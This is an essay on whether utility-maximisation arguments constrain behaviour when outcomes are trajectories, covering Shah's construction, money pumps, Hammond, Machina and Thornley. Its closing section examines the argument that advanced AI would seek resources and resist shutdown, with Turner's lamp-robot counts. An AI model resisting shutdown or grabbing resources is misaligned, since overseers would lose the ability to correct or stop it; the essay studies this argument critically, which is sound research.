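Every deterministic policy maximises expected utility for some function over trajectories, as long as the trajectories include the agent's actions and we can choose the function after learning the policy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a short proof in 2018 while criticising the argument that a very intelligent machine must maximise expected utility and must therefore pursue goals. In static choice, theorists had to redescribe the outcomes to explain away a violation of the axioms, but trajectories that include actions already contain the detail Shah's proof needs.

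### Shah's construction

Let h be the history up to some step, and a the action the agent takes next. For a given policy, Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at each step. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so if the number of steps is fixed, no other policy has a higher expected total. A policy that takes a different action after some history that might occur has a lower expected total. The proof requires no assumptions about the environment, so the same function works in every environment.

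Suppose someone's policy for the two days is to stay at home on both, but to spend the second day at the sea if they somehow spent the first day there. The first column of numbers below gives Shah's utilities, and the other two give variants.

| Trajectory | Shah's function | Nothing from the first deviation on | 0 for following, −1 for deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| HS | 1 | 1 | −1 |
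| SH | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| SS | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All three functions make HH the best trajectory. The variants matter when the agent can end the interaction. Suppose a traveller on a three-day trip can leave on any morning, and their policy is to leave on the first morning but stay on later mornings if they are still there. Following this policy earns a utility of 1 and ends the trip. Staying for all three days earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy isn't optimal under Shah's original function.

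A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out this problem and suggested giving the agent 0 from its first deviation onwards. Until an agent deviates, it faces the same histories with the same probabilities as an agent that follows the policy. From then on, the deviating agent gets 0, while the other gets at least 1. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming that the interaction never ends.

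The last column shows a simpler repair, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Each action the policy might take earns 0, and any other action earns −1. Following the policy therefore always earns 0, the most any trajectory can earn, whether or not the agent can end the interaction.

### What the function leaves out

We have to know the policy before we can write down any of these functions, so they can't help us predict it. Many other utility functions also fit the same behaviour. If someone spends the first day at home and the second at the sea, their behaviour is optimal under the variety-lover's utility function, the utility function of the person who cares only about the second day, and Shah's. But if they had spent the first day at the sea, the three functions would rank their options for the second day differently.

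The result also doesn't show that the agent has goals in the ordinary sense. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Unlike a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible, it has no reason to avoid breaking down. If it does break down, we can say that it was maximising a function that gives the highest utility to breaking down at exactly that moment. Shah finds it hard to see such a robot as having any preferences.

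That function fits the twitches the robot happened to make, but not the random process that produced them. Suppose someone stays at home on the first day and then goes to the sea with probability q. Their expected utility is

q · u(HS) + (1 − q) · u(HH)

They would do better to go to the sea for certain if u(HS) is higher than u(HH), and to stay at home for certain if it is lower. Randomising is optimal only if the two utilities are equal, and then every value of q is equally good, including 0 and 1.

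The same is true over any fixed number of steps. Following a randomising policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random before the first step, so its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies. That average can equal the highest possible value only if every deterministic policy with a positive weight does. A utility function can therefore make a randomising policy optimal, but never the only optimal policy. (Two policies count as the same here if they give every trajectory the same probability.) The scoring in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is an example, since any policy that uses only the permitted actions earns 0, whatever probabilities it gives them.

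Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than choose between her children, also maximises some utility function over trajectories, because the trajectory includes her act of tossing the coin.

### What the axioms still rule out

Shah's result is about policies, not the preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms constrain. An agent that chooses between two options each morning for two days has eight deterministic policies, because a policy specifies the first choice and a second choice for each possible first day. Shah's function can make any of the eight optimal. But if someone compares the four possible trajectories in pairs, without ties, the six comparisons can be answered in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Only 24 of these are transitive, and no utility function on the trajectories fits the other 40.

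Preferences over lotteries give us more ways to detect an inconsistency. Someone might prefer HS to SH, but prefer an even chance of SH or HH to an even chance of HS or HH. The first preference requires u(HS) to be greater than u(SH), and the second requires the opposite.

We can't observe most of these preferences, though. The person lives through only one trajectory, which tells us at most that they preferred it to the others they could have had. If we offer them a second choice to test the first, both choices become part of one longer trajectory. The axioms still restrict what an agent can prefer on a fixed domain, but we learn nothing about the agent by choosing a utility function afterwards to fit its behaviour.

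One reviewer objected that Shah's argument is weaker if we know everything a system would do in other circumstances, and that we can find this out for many systems. Shah agreed that, given this information, it isn't empty to say that an agent maximises expected utility. But he replied that he was criticising an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent, and we can't work out from that alone what the system would do in any particular case.

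This concession needs a qualification, because a policy already includes what the agent would do after histories that never occur, and Shah's function fits the whole policy. Suppose someone chooses HS when all four trajectories are available, but chooses HH when a cancelled train forces them to spend the first day at home. No utility function on the four trajectories can make both choices uniquely best. If the trajectories also record whether the train was cancelled, a utility function can. An agent can respond only to differences it observes, so evidence about what it would do in other circumstances counts against a utility function only if the function's domain leaves out something the agent can observe.

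### Fixing the utility function first

Observed behaviour can also conflict with expected utility theory if we fix the utility function before observing it. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), de Oliveira and Lamba imagine an analyst who knows an agent's utility for each sequence of actions in each state of nature, but not what the agent believed at the start or learned along the way. After watching the agent act, the analyst asks whether any combination of initial beliefs and flow of information could make those actions optimal.

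In one of their examples, a firm can bet on technology X or technology Y. The bet pays 5 if the firm picks the better technology and 3 if it doesn't. The firm can also wait and bet later, but waiting multiplies the payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose we see the firm wait. It can get at most 5δ. Tossing a coin and betting at once would have given it an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4, whichever technology is better. So if δ is below 0.8, no information could justify waiting. If δ is 0.8 or more, waiting is optimal for a firm that considers the technologies equally promising and expects to find out which is better.

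A second example shows why it isn't enough to compare a firm's actions with one alternative. The firm can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If it completes both, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones.

| Conditions | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In both states of nature, investing and then pulling back is worse than not investing. But a rational company might do it if it hears good news before the first round and bad news before the second. We can't object that it shouldn't have invested if it was going to pull back, because it didn't know that it would.

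De Oliveira and Lamba turn this into a general test using deviation rules. A deviation rule specifies what the agent does instead of its planned action, based only on the actions it has planned up to that point. "If you were going to wait, toss a coin and bet now" is a valid rule, but "Bet now on whatever you would have chosen after waiting" isn't, because the firm doesn't yet know what it would have chosen. They prove that no information can justify a sequence of actions if and only if some deviation rule improves on that sequence in every state of nature and never makes any other sequence worse.

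For the company, the obvious rule is never to invest. This saves 1 whenever the company would have pulled back, but loses 2 if it would have invested twice in good conditions. The rule therefore doesn't rule out pulling back. It does limit how often it can happen. Suppose a fraction p of many such companies invest and then pull back. Switching to the rule would raise their average payoff by at least

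p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

which is positive if p is more than ⅔. A fraction of exactly ⅔ is possible. Suppose that good and bad conditions are equally likely and that, before the second round, ⅔ of the companies in good conditions receive encouraging news and all the others receive discouraging news. After discouraging news, the chance of good conditions is ¼, so investing again is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as pulling back. The limit applies only if the companies receive their news independently. If they all read the same newspaper, they could all rationally pull back together.

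The analyst can also infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour. If the firm in the first example is rational and waits, δ must be at least 0.8. If δ is 0.9, at most 3 − 2/0.9, or about 78 percent, of such firms can wait and then choose X. These conclusions are weaker for agents who dislike risk. If a firm's utility is the square root of its payoff, tossing a coin is less attractive, and waiting can be rational whenever δ is at least about 0.79.

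The utility functions in these examples are defined over whole sequences of actions, so using trajectories as outcomes doesn't by itself make the theory empty. If the analyst could change the function after seeing the firm wait, they could explain the waiting at any value of δ by adding a large enough bonus for it.

### Limiting utility to states at a time

Usually we don't know an agent's utility function in advance, so several people have proposed excluding some kinds of function. The most familiar proposal is to allow only functions over states at a time, where those states contain no record of the agent's actions. Suppose someone's policy is to spend the second day wherever they didn't spend the first. If their utility depends only on the final state, going to the sea after a day at home is optimal only if the sea is at least as good as home, and going home after a day at the sea is optimal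 only if home is at least as good as the sea. The policy is therefore optimal only if they are indifferent between the two, in which case all eight policies are optimal.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, points out that indifference makes any behaviour consistent with a utility function over states. We could rule out agents who are indifferent too often, but someone would have to decide how often is too often. We could instead ask which policies make up the full set of optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that if rewards depend only on states, some sets of policies can't be the full set of optimal policies, because they imply incoherent preferences over states. In the two-day example, any utility function over final states that makes switching places optimal also makes staying put optimal.

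Ngo has two further objections. The first is that the restriction excludes reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. There may be no reliable record of whether anyone read it in earlier years, so a single state may not determine whether you have succeeded. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

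Second, nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. If you refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, we would normally call your preferences inconsistent. But the second time, you remember having refused. We usually ignore differences like this, although none of the axioms requires us to. Shah likewise doubts that a restriction to states is enough, unless the states are coarse enough to include only features that people care about.

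Ngo also argues that if an agent has imperfect information, some strange initial beliefs will always justify what it does. The example of the firm that waits shows that this holds only if the agent's preferences are also left open. If the payoffs are fixed and δ is below 0.8, no beliefs, however strange, justify waiting.

### Grouping trajectories by what matters

Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, suggested keeping trajectories but grouping them into coarser outcomes. Two trajectories would belong to the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Such processes would include people, companies and the training of AI systems. Dai also noted that decision theorists often take outcomes to be coarse descriptions of what people might care about.

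Suppose a robot twitches left or right thirty times. There are more than a billion possible sequences, and presumably nobody cares which one occurs. They therefore all count as one outcome and must have the same utility, which rules out Shah's function because it singles out the sequence the robot actually produced. The robot's behaviour could still be optimal, since all the sequences are tied. To show that it isn't, we would need an alternative that differs in some way that matters, such as by saving the battery for something useful.

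This resembles Broome's rule that outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, but Dai's version depends on what optimisers actually care about, which is a factual question. Ngo replied that if we rely on facts about which goals to expect, arguing through coherence doesn't help very much.

### Preferring simple functions

Shah's function for a complicated policy is itself complicated, so we might allow only simple utility functions. The commenter who suggested this argued that a policy with no pattern would need a table of instructions larger than the physical universe. Shah answered that some purposeless behaviour, such as the twitching robot's, is very simple.

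We can compare explanations instead of setting a limit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, which maximises a function. In the most general version of the method, an n-bit description starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and an observer updates these weights on what the system does. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach the ground, since we would have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. A neural network that plays go well is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal of winning is easy to state, while the rule it follows involves a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

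Shah's function starts with less weight than the device's rule alone, because it contains the whole rule plus an instruction to reward actions that match it. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the function starts with about a thousandth of the rule's weight.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such functions, however, even for agents that have goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann consider explanations of an agent's policy that combine a reward function with a method of planning. One gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other, and assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They prove that this is among the shortest explanations of the policy in any reasonable programming language.

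Any explanation of a policy must contain enough information to work the policy out. Suppose a short program finds good go moves by planning how to win. With a few extra lines, we can turn it into a description of a reward function that gives 1 for each move the program would make. Explaining the moves as maximising this artificial reward is then almost as short as explaining them as planning to win, and may be shorter than an accurate account of a human player's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions, which we can't get from behaviour alone, about what people want or how rational they are.

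Orseau and colleagues face a related problem, because any agent can also be described as a device whose rule includes a planning program. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most roughly the length of that program. They suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. Describing a go player as a device that runs a planning program would then be penalised for the time the program spends planning.

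### Treating all times alike

Arbitrary behaviour is easy to explain with a utility function that singles out particular moments, so we could require the reward for an action to be the same whenever the agent takes it in the same state. But any policy that depends only on the current state, however pointless, is still optimal if the agent scores 0 for following it and −1 for deviating, and this scoring meets the requirement.

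The requirement does prevent some policies that change over time from being uniquely optimal. Suppose someone stays at the sea for ever, swimming on odd days and reading on even ones. If the state is only "at the sea" and the discount is constant, they face the same problem every morning, so if swimming is best on the first day it is also best on the second. Their policy can be optimal only if swimming and reading are equally good. It can become uniquely optimal if we add the previous day's activity to the state, as we did for the variety-lover.

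Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, but their result doesn't give us a test of behaviour either. We would have to know all the policies an agent considers acceptable, and we can't learn that by watching it follow one of them.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo lists the restrictions we would need to add for the claim that highly optimised agents appear coherent to mean anything. We would have to classify outcomes by the features that people consider important, leave out goals that extend over time, require reasonable initial beliefs, and exclude agents that are indifferent too often. He argues that the mathematical results don't support the claim with these restrictions, because they don't contain ideas like "important" or "reasonable". The restrictions then determine which behaviour we expect, rather than the theorem. Ngo would rather discuss openly whether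 an agent is goal-directed and accept that this is partly subjective.

The reviewer who raised the point about other circumstances thinks this concedes too much, because limited resources are everywhere and even a bacterium has to use them efficiently. If we assume that a swimming *E. coli* needs food and has limited energy, we can use the theorems to predict how it should search, and an experiment could prove those predictions wrong. Shah agrees that for a particular system it is often easy and obvious what to count as a resource, and that the theorems then have real content. But the axioms don't imply that the bacterium needs food or has limited energy, so Ngo is right that we can't use them to predict what an unfamiliar agent will want.

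## Do money-pump arguments work when outcomes are trajectories?

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that violating the axioms is irrational. The argument compares what the agent has at the end with what it had at the start, so it works only if the agent doesn't care how it got from one to the other.

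### Three trades

Suppose a hotel has three rooms, A, B and C. A guest prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and would pay $1 each time to move to the room they prefer. They start in room A with $10.

| | Room | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | $10 |
| After one trade | B | $9 |
| After two trades | C | $8 |
| After three trades | A | $7 |

The guest is back in room A with $3 less. If they prefer room A and $10 to room A and $7, acting on their preferences has made them worse off. Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*, although the book's argument for continuity is only close to a money pump.

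Now suppose each trade happens on a different morning, so the guest sleeps in A, B, C and A on four successive nights. Suppose also that they enjoy moving round the hotel in this order, and that their utility is the number of dollars they have left plus 2 for every move.

| Rooms on the four nights | Money left | Moves | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | $10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, A, A, B | $9 | 1 | 11 |
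| A, A, B, C | $8 | 2 | 12 |
| A, B, C, A | $7 | 3 | 13 |

This guest makes the same three trades and pays the same $3, but ranks the whole sequence above staying put. Their ranking of trajectories is complete and transitive, and by that ranking they have lost nothing. We can't tell from the trades alone which kind of guest we are watching, because Shah's construction shows that for any series of trades, some utility function over trajectories makes it optimal.

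The money-pump argument therefore needs several assumptions:

- The guest's preferences are about which room they have at a given time, not about the order in which they have the rooms.
- Money is part of what they value, and a dollar is too little to reverse any of their preferences between rooms.
- Their earlier trades don't affect what they prefer now.

Without the second assumption, the guest either loses nothing that matters to them or refuses to pay. A guest who enjoys moving violates the first assumption, and one who tires of a room after a night violates the third.

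### Preferring a state and moving to it

The argument also assumes that an agent always moves to a state it prefers and never to one it likes less. In the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist points out that an agent that plans ahead won't behave like this. Suppose it likes C best, then A, then B, and it is in A and can reach C only through B. It should move to B, although it prefers A to B. A preference between two states determines which one the agent would choose if it could have either and nothing happened afterwards. What it will do also depends on which moves are available.

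nostalgebraist applies this to cyclic preferences. If the states A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, going round the cycle can't harm it, because it ends in exactly the state where it began. To describe a loss, we have to include money in the state. The agent then goes from "A with $10" to "A with $7", and it can't get back, because no available move makes $3 appear. That is a fact about the world, and an agent that can plan could take it into account before making the first trade. nostalgebraist concludes that money pumps work only on agents that can't plan, and that such agents would also do badly with ordinary preferences.

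Several readers replied that preferences should be over whole histories. On this view, an agent that happily pays to go round the cycle forever just prefers that history of the world, and is not irrational by the standards of orthodox decision theory. nostalgebraist answered that nobody ever chooses between complete histories of their life, that the theory would then rule out almost nothing, and that famous arguments about sequences of decisions, including money pumps, would no longer make sense.

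The last of these objections goes too far, as one reader showed with an example about shirts. Suppose you like to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pay $1 to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. You aren't a money pump, since you get what you want each time. Now suppose that for next Monday you prefer yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. You have a ticket for a red shirt. You exchange it for a yellow ticket, then exchange that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red one back. On Monday you wear red, as you would have anyway, but you have a dollar less.

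Your outcomes here can still be whole histories. The money pump works because you rank them only by Monday's shirt and how much money you have, so the exchanges themselves make no difference to you. The researcher Steven Byrnes likewise suggested understanding a circular preference as a preference about the state of the world at a particular future time. Whether the argument works depends on which differences between trajectories the agent cares about.

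### Does foresight help?

Whether planning protects you depends on how you plan and on what happens after you refuse a trade. Suppose you start with a red shirt ticket and $10. Each exchange of tickets costs $1, and you prefer the next colour even at that price. You know that a dealer intends to offer you yellow, then green, then red.

First, suppose the dealer leaves as soon as you refuse. We can work backwards from the third offer, which you would accept if you reached it, ending with red and $7. At the second offer, you would therefore be choosing between yellow with $9 and red with $7, and you would refuse because you prefer yellow to red. So at the first offer you are choosing between red with $10 and yellow with $9. You accept it and refuse the second, having paid a dollar for a colour you prefer.

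Now suppose the dealer makes three offers whatever you do, each time offering the next colour after the one you hold. You will accept the last offer whichever ticket you have. So if you accept the second offer, you end up one colour further round the cycle than if you refuse it, and you always prefer the colour that is one further on. The same is true of the first offer. You therefore accept all three and end with a red ticket and $7, even though you foresaw everything.

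You could have kept the $3 by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this resolute choice and contrasts it with sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and plans around them, as in the two calculations above. A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best without considering whether they will carry it out. The encyclopedia suggests that resolute choice may not make sense, because someone who refuses a trade they prefer to make doesn't seem to prefer it after all. If they value keeping to their plans, that should be part of the outcome.

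Planning can stop a money pump, as nostalgebraist argues, but it doesn't always. In a footnote, nostalgebraist acknowledges a deeper problem: cyclic preferences may leave a planner with no best outcome to plan for.

### Inconsistency without exploitation

Some defenders of the argument don't mind if nobody could ever exploit the agent, because they think a money pump only reveals a conflict that is already there. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, discusses a version by Gustafsson that involves no sequence of trades. We offer the hotel guest all three rooms at once. Whichever they choose, they prefer another they could have had, so they can't satisfy the requirement never to choose an option when a better one is available.

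The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou replied that the original money pump is a distraction in this case, since neither the money nor the trades matter. Thoma adds that the requirement needs a justification. It makes sense for people who have a most preferred option, because it leads them to that option. For a guest with cyclic preferences, another rule might be appropriate. Thomas Schwartz proposed one in 1972. It allows someone to choose any option from a set if no option outside the set is better than any option in it, and no smaller set within it has the same property. If the hotel also has a windowless room D that the guest likes less than the other three, the rule permits A, B or C but not D.

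However, this rule also lets the guest waste money. Suppose they can have A, B, C, or A⁻, which is A with a pointless $1 fee.

| Option | Better than | Worse than |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, A⁻ | B |
| B | A, A⁻ | C |
| C | B | A, A⁻ |
| A⁻ | C | A, B |

Options C and A⁻ are each better than one other option and worse than two. Thoma argues that no rule based only on comparisons between outcomes could allow C and forbid A⁻. Yet paying the fee seems foolish, while choosing C doesn't. To explain the difference, we need to know that the guest wants money and that A⁻ is the same as A but with less money. Andreou's principle is that you shouldn't end up with an option that is identical to an available alternative except for being worse in one respect you care about.

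The guest who cares only about their room and their money violates this principle, and so does the exchange of shirt tickets. The guest who likes moving does not violate it, because four nights in A with $10 left and a tour of the hotel with $7 left differ in more than money.

A ranking of trajectories can also be cyclic. Someone might prefer the tour to staying in A, staying in A to four nights in B, and four nights in B to the tour. Offering them all three trajectories at once would expose the conflict, as it does for rooms, but watching them make a series of trades would not, because all the trades belong to a single trajectory. So if we accept the requirement that Thoma questions, the defence is a reason to accept transitivity in both domains, but the trades can be evidence of a violation only in the coarser one.

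Thoma's conclusion is even weaker. People with cyclic preferences could avoid a money pump by occasionally acting against those preferences or temporarily changing them. Thoma thinks doing so is irrational only for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time.

### Hammond's argument for independence

In the examples so far, the agent knows what each choice will lead to. When chance is involved, the main dispute is about independence. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the whole of expected utility theory from requirements on how an agent behaves in decision trees. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state the two main ones separately:

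- Consistency: the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and in every tree it follows a plan that gives it the best lottery available there.
- Consequentialism: what the agent chooses at any point in a tree depends only on what it can still reach from that point.

Hammond's consequentialism is about which parts of a tree matter, whereas Perea asks whether a ranking of consequences lies behind a player's choices.

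To derive independence, suppose an agent chooses lottery p when its only alternative is q. Now put the same choice in a larger tree, where the agent reaches it with probability α and otherwise gets lottery r. By consequentialism, it must still choose p when it gets there. Its overall lottery is then αp + (1−α)r, when it could have had αq + (1−α)r. By consistency, the first must be at least as good as the second, which is what independence requires. With a continuity condition, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then implies that the agent maximizes expected utility.

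Allais's lotteries show how violating independence can lead someone to abandon a plan they thought best. Suppose a ball is drawn from 100 numbered balls, and the agent learns whether it is one of the first eleven before making any choice. If it isn't, they get 100 million francs in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it is, they choose in both problems between 100 million for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million on ten of the eleven balls and nothing on the other. In the second problem, someone who agrees with Allais plans to gamble. But suppose they would take the certain 100 million if this choice were the only one they faced. By consequentialism, they will also take it here instead of gambling as planned.

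If the agent foresees abandoning the plan to gamble, they would pay someone at the start to commit them to it, although they could keep to the plan for free. If they would instead gamble when their only decision is between the gamble and the certain sum, the same difficulty arises in the first problem, because there they planned to take the certain sum.

### Machina's reply

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects consequentialism. He argues that it assumes possibilities that didn't come about can no longer matter, which people who violate independence deny. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says that for such people a past risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Someone in the second problem who learns that the ball is one of the first eleven has already faced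 and escaped an 89 percent chance of getting nothing. They may reasonably carry out their plan, and so choose differently from someone who never faced that chance.

Machina also uses the example of a mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets a treat. Suppose she tosses it and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and demands another toss. If she ignores the past, she has to agree, and will have to agree again whenever he loses. Machina thinks she can answer that she has already tossed the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate has mostly been about attitudes to risk and ambiguity, but that similar considerations apply to fairness.

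If outcomes are trajectories, which record whether she tossed a coin, the mother doesn't violate consequentialism. After the toss she faces a different choice than she did before, so she can refuse her son without ignoring the outcomes she can still reach.

Allais's choices are harder to defend in this way. Suppose a trajectory records the draw, the agent's decision and the payment. If one of the first eleven balls is drawn and the agent takes the certain sum, the trajectory is the same in both problems, which differ only in what the other 89 balls would have paid. A utility function over these trajectories therefore can't make it strictly better to take the certain sum in one problem and to gamble in the other. To defend the choices, we have to include the risk itself in the outcome, for example as "100 million, after surviving an 89 percent chance of nothing".

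### Putting past risks into the outcome

Hammond does not object to such additions. In his framework, anything that should affect a decision, including regret, belongs in the description of its consequences. Machina's agent can then satisfy consequentialism, and the two sides no longer disagree about whether to look only at consequences.

But including past risks in outcomes undermines the derivation of independence, which put the same choice between p and q in two trees, once alone and once after a risk. An outcome such as "100 million, after surviving an 89 percent chance of nothing" can't occur in a tree without that chance. The two trees therefore no longer contain the same choice, and what the agent does in one has no implications for the other.

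Hammond can restore the derivation by considering every tree we could build from the outcomes, whether or not it makes sense. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022), a later version of the argument, explicitly assumes an unrestricted domain of finite decision trees. That domain would include a tree in which an agent is certain from the start to receive 100 million after surviving a risk that the tree doesn't contain. This is the same kind of impossibility as Savage's act that leaves you soaked by rain on a dry day. A defender of independence must either ask agents to choose in impossible trees or go beyond consequentialism, which doesn't settle which risks count, and argue, as Broome might, that past risks are not a good enough reason to distinguish outcomes.

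Thoma has a different objection, which applies even if we leave past risks out of the outcomes. We could judge an agent by its preferences between the lotteries still open to it, or between those that were open at the start. The first standard supports choosing the certain 100 million later, and the second supports keeping to the plan. Hammond's argument needs the agent to satisfy both standards, and Thoma sees no reason why someone who doesn't already accept independence should care about doing so. This seems right as a reply to the claim that violating independence is self-defeating, although an agent who pays for a commitment still loses money that someone who satisfies independence would keep.

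Gul and Lantto propose a compromise they call weak consequentialism. Suppose a lottery was among the best available at the start and is still available, and the agent has gained no new options since. Then choosing that lottery must still be acceptable. The agent can't be disappointed, because it hasn't lost the best option, and it can't be elated, because it has no new ones.

Gul and Lantto prove that this condition is equivalent to betweenness, a weaker version of independence, for consistent agents whose preferences are continuous and who prefer better chances of more money. Under betweenness, if you are indifferent between two lotteries, you must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The condition is also equivalent to being able to plan for each contingency separately. Suppose two of your best plans for getting to work are "drive if it rains, cycle if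 it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny". Then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must be just as good.

Betweenness allows many violations of independence, but it rules out the mother's preference for tossing a coin if outcomes specify only who gets the treat. Gul and Lantto accept this and suggest that concerns about fairness may be less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

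### Thornley's criticism of coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorems exist.

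The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show what follows if preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they rely on disputable assumptions about how agents choose.

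Thornley concentrates on completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Picking one because you had to wouldn't show that you were indifferent.

Here is a money pump for someone with such a gap. You own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You have no preference against accepting, so you might. Then they offer you the egg back for the album and a dollar. You might accept again, and you would then have paid a dollar for an egg you already owned. But your preferences didn't require either trade. Thornley suggests that you can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one you previously turned down. When you took the album, you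 turned down the chance to keep the egg for free, so under this policy you now refuse to pay a dollar to get it back.

If your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming, this policy never makes you act against a preference. Suppose it did. You turned down X and now have to choose between Y and Z. You prefer Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because you prefer X to Y. By transitivity, you also prefer X to Z. Both options are then worse than X, and you would have foreseen this and kept X.

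Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other, and would never pay a positive total for a series of moves that ends where it began. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise it would pay a positive total for the three moves. Thornley accepted the result but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than proving that the agent maximises expected utility.

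By the end, the two agreed on most of the facts. Shah accepted that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, but he considered this an odd definition of a coherence theorem. He also thought that critics, including himself, had already made the point about completeness in other words when they observed that the arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences. Thornley still thought it worth correcting a claim that many writers had repeated.

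Shah's theorem also depends on what counts as a world. He acknowledges that fixed prices rule out preferences that change with time. If a world includes its own history, nobody can return to the world they started in. The hotel guest's second stay in room A is in a different world from the first, because by then they have already stayed in B and C.

Thornley's policy depends on the past too. Under it, you may trade the album and a dollar for the egg only if you have never turned down the egg for free. A defender of completeness could object that the earlier refusal is over and shouldn't affect what you do now, as Hammond holds about past risks. Someone who accepts Machina's reply has little reason to agree with this objection.

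If outcomes are trajectories, "paying a dollar for the egg after turning it down when it was free" is a separate outcome, and a utility function can rank it below keeping the album. We can then describe someone who follows Thornley's policy as maximising utility over trajectories, even though they have no preference between the egg and the album.

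## What does the choice of domain change in arguments about advanced AI?

A common argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous has two steps. The first is that a capable agent won't let others exploit it, and will therefore maximise expected utility. The second is that, for almost any utility function, an agent does better if it has more resources and keeps running, so it will try to gain resources and resist shutdown. The first step is meant to apply to outcomes of any kind, but the second depends on what the utility function is defined over. For example, Shah's function rewards an agent for doing what its policy would have done anyway, so a twitching robot with that function gains nothing from extra resources. The argument therefore needs an assumption about the domain when it moves from "some utility function" to "almost any utility function".

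The second step is a form of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that certain intermediate aims, such as survival, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

### Counting rankings

The AI researcher Alex Turner has tried to make "almost any" precise by counting utility functions. In a small example, a robot controls a lamp, and its operators try to switch the robot off on the first morning. If it lets them, the lamp stays dark. If it stays on, it presses one of three buttons each day to turn the lamp red, green or blue.

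Suppose an outcome is the lamp's final colour. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties. Darkness comes first in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot can reach the best outcome only by staying on. If every ranking is equally likely, the robot has a ¾ chance of resisting shutdown. This probability changes if we let the robot run for ten days and define outcomes differently.

| What an outcome is | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes if it stays on | Share of rankings that favour staying on |
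|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
| The sequence of buttons and colours | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

Turner reaches the same conclusions in general. Instrumental convergence is moderate when utility depends on states at a time, extremely strong when it depends on sequences of observations, and absent when it depends on action-observation histories. In the last case, the best policy for a randomly chosen utility function looks like random twitching.

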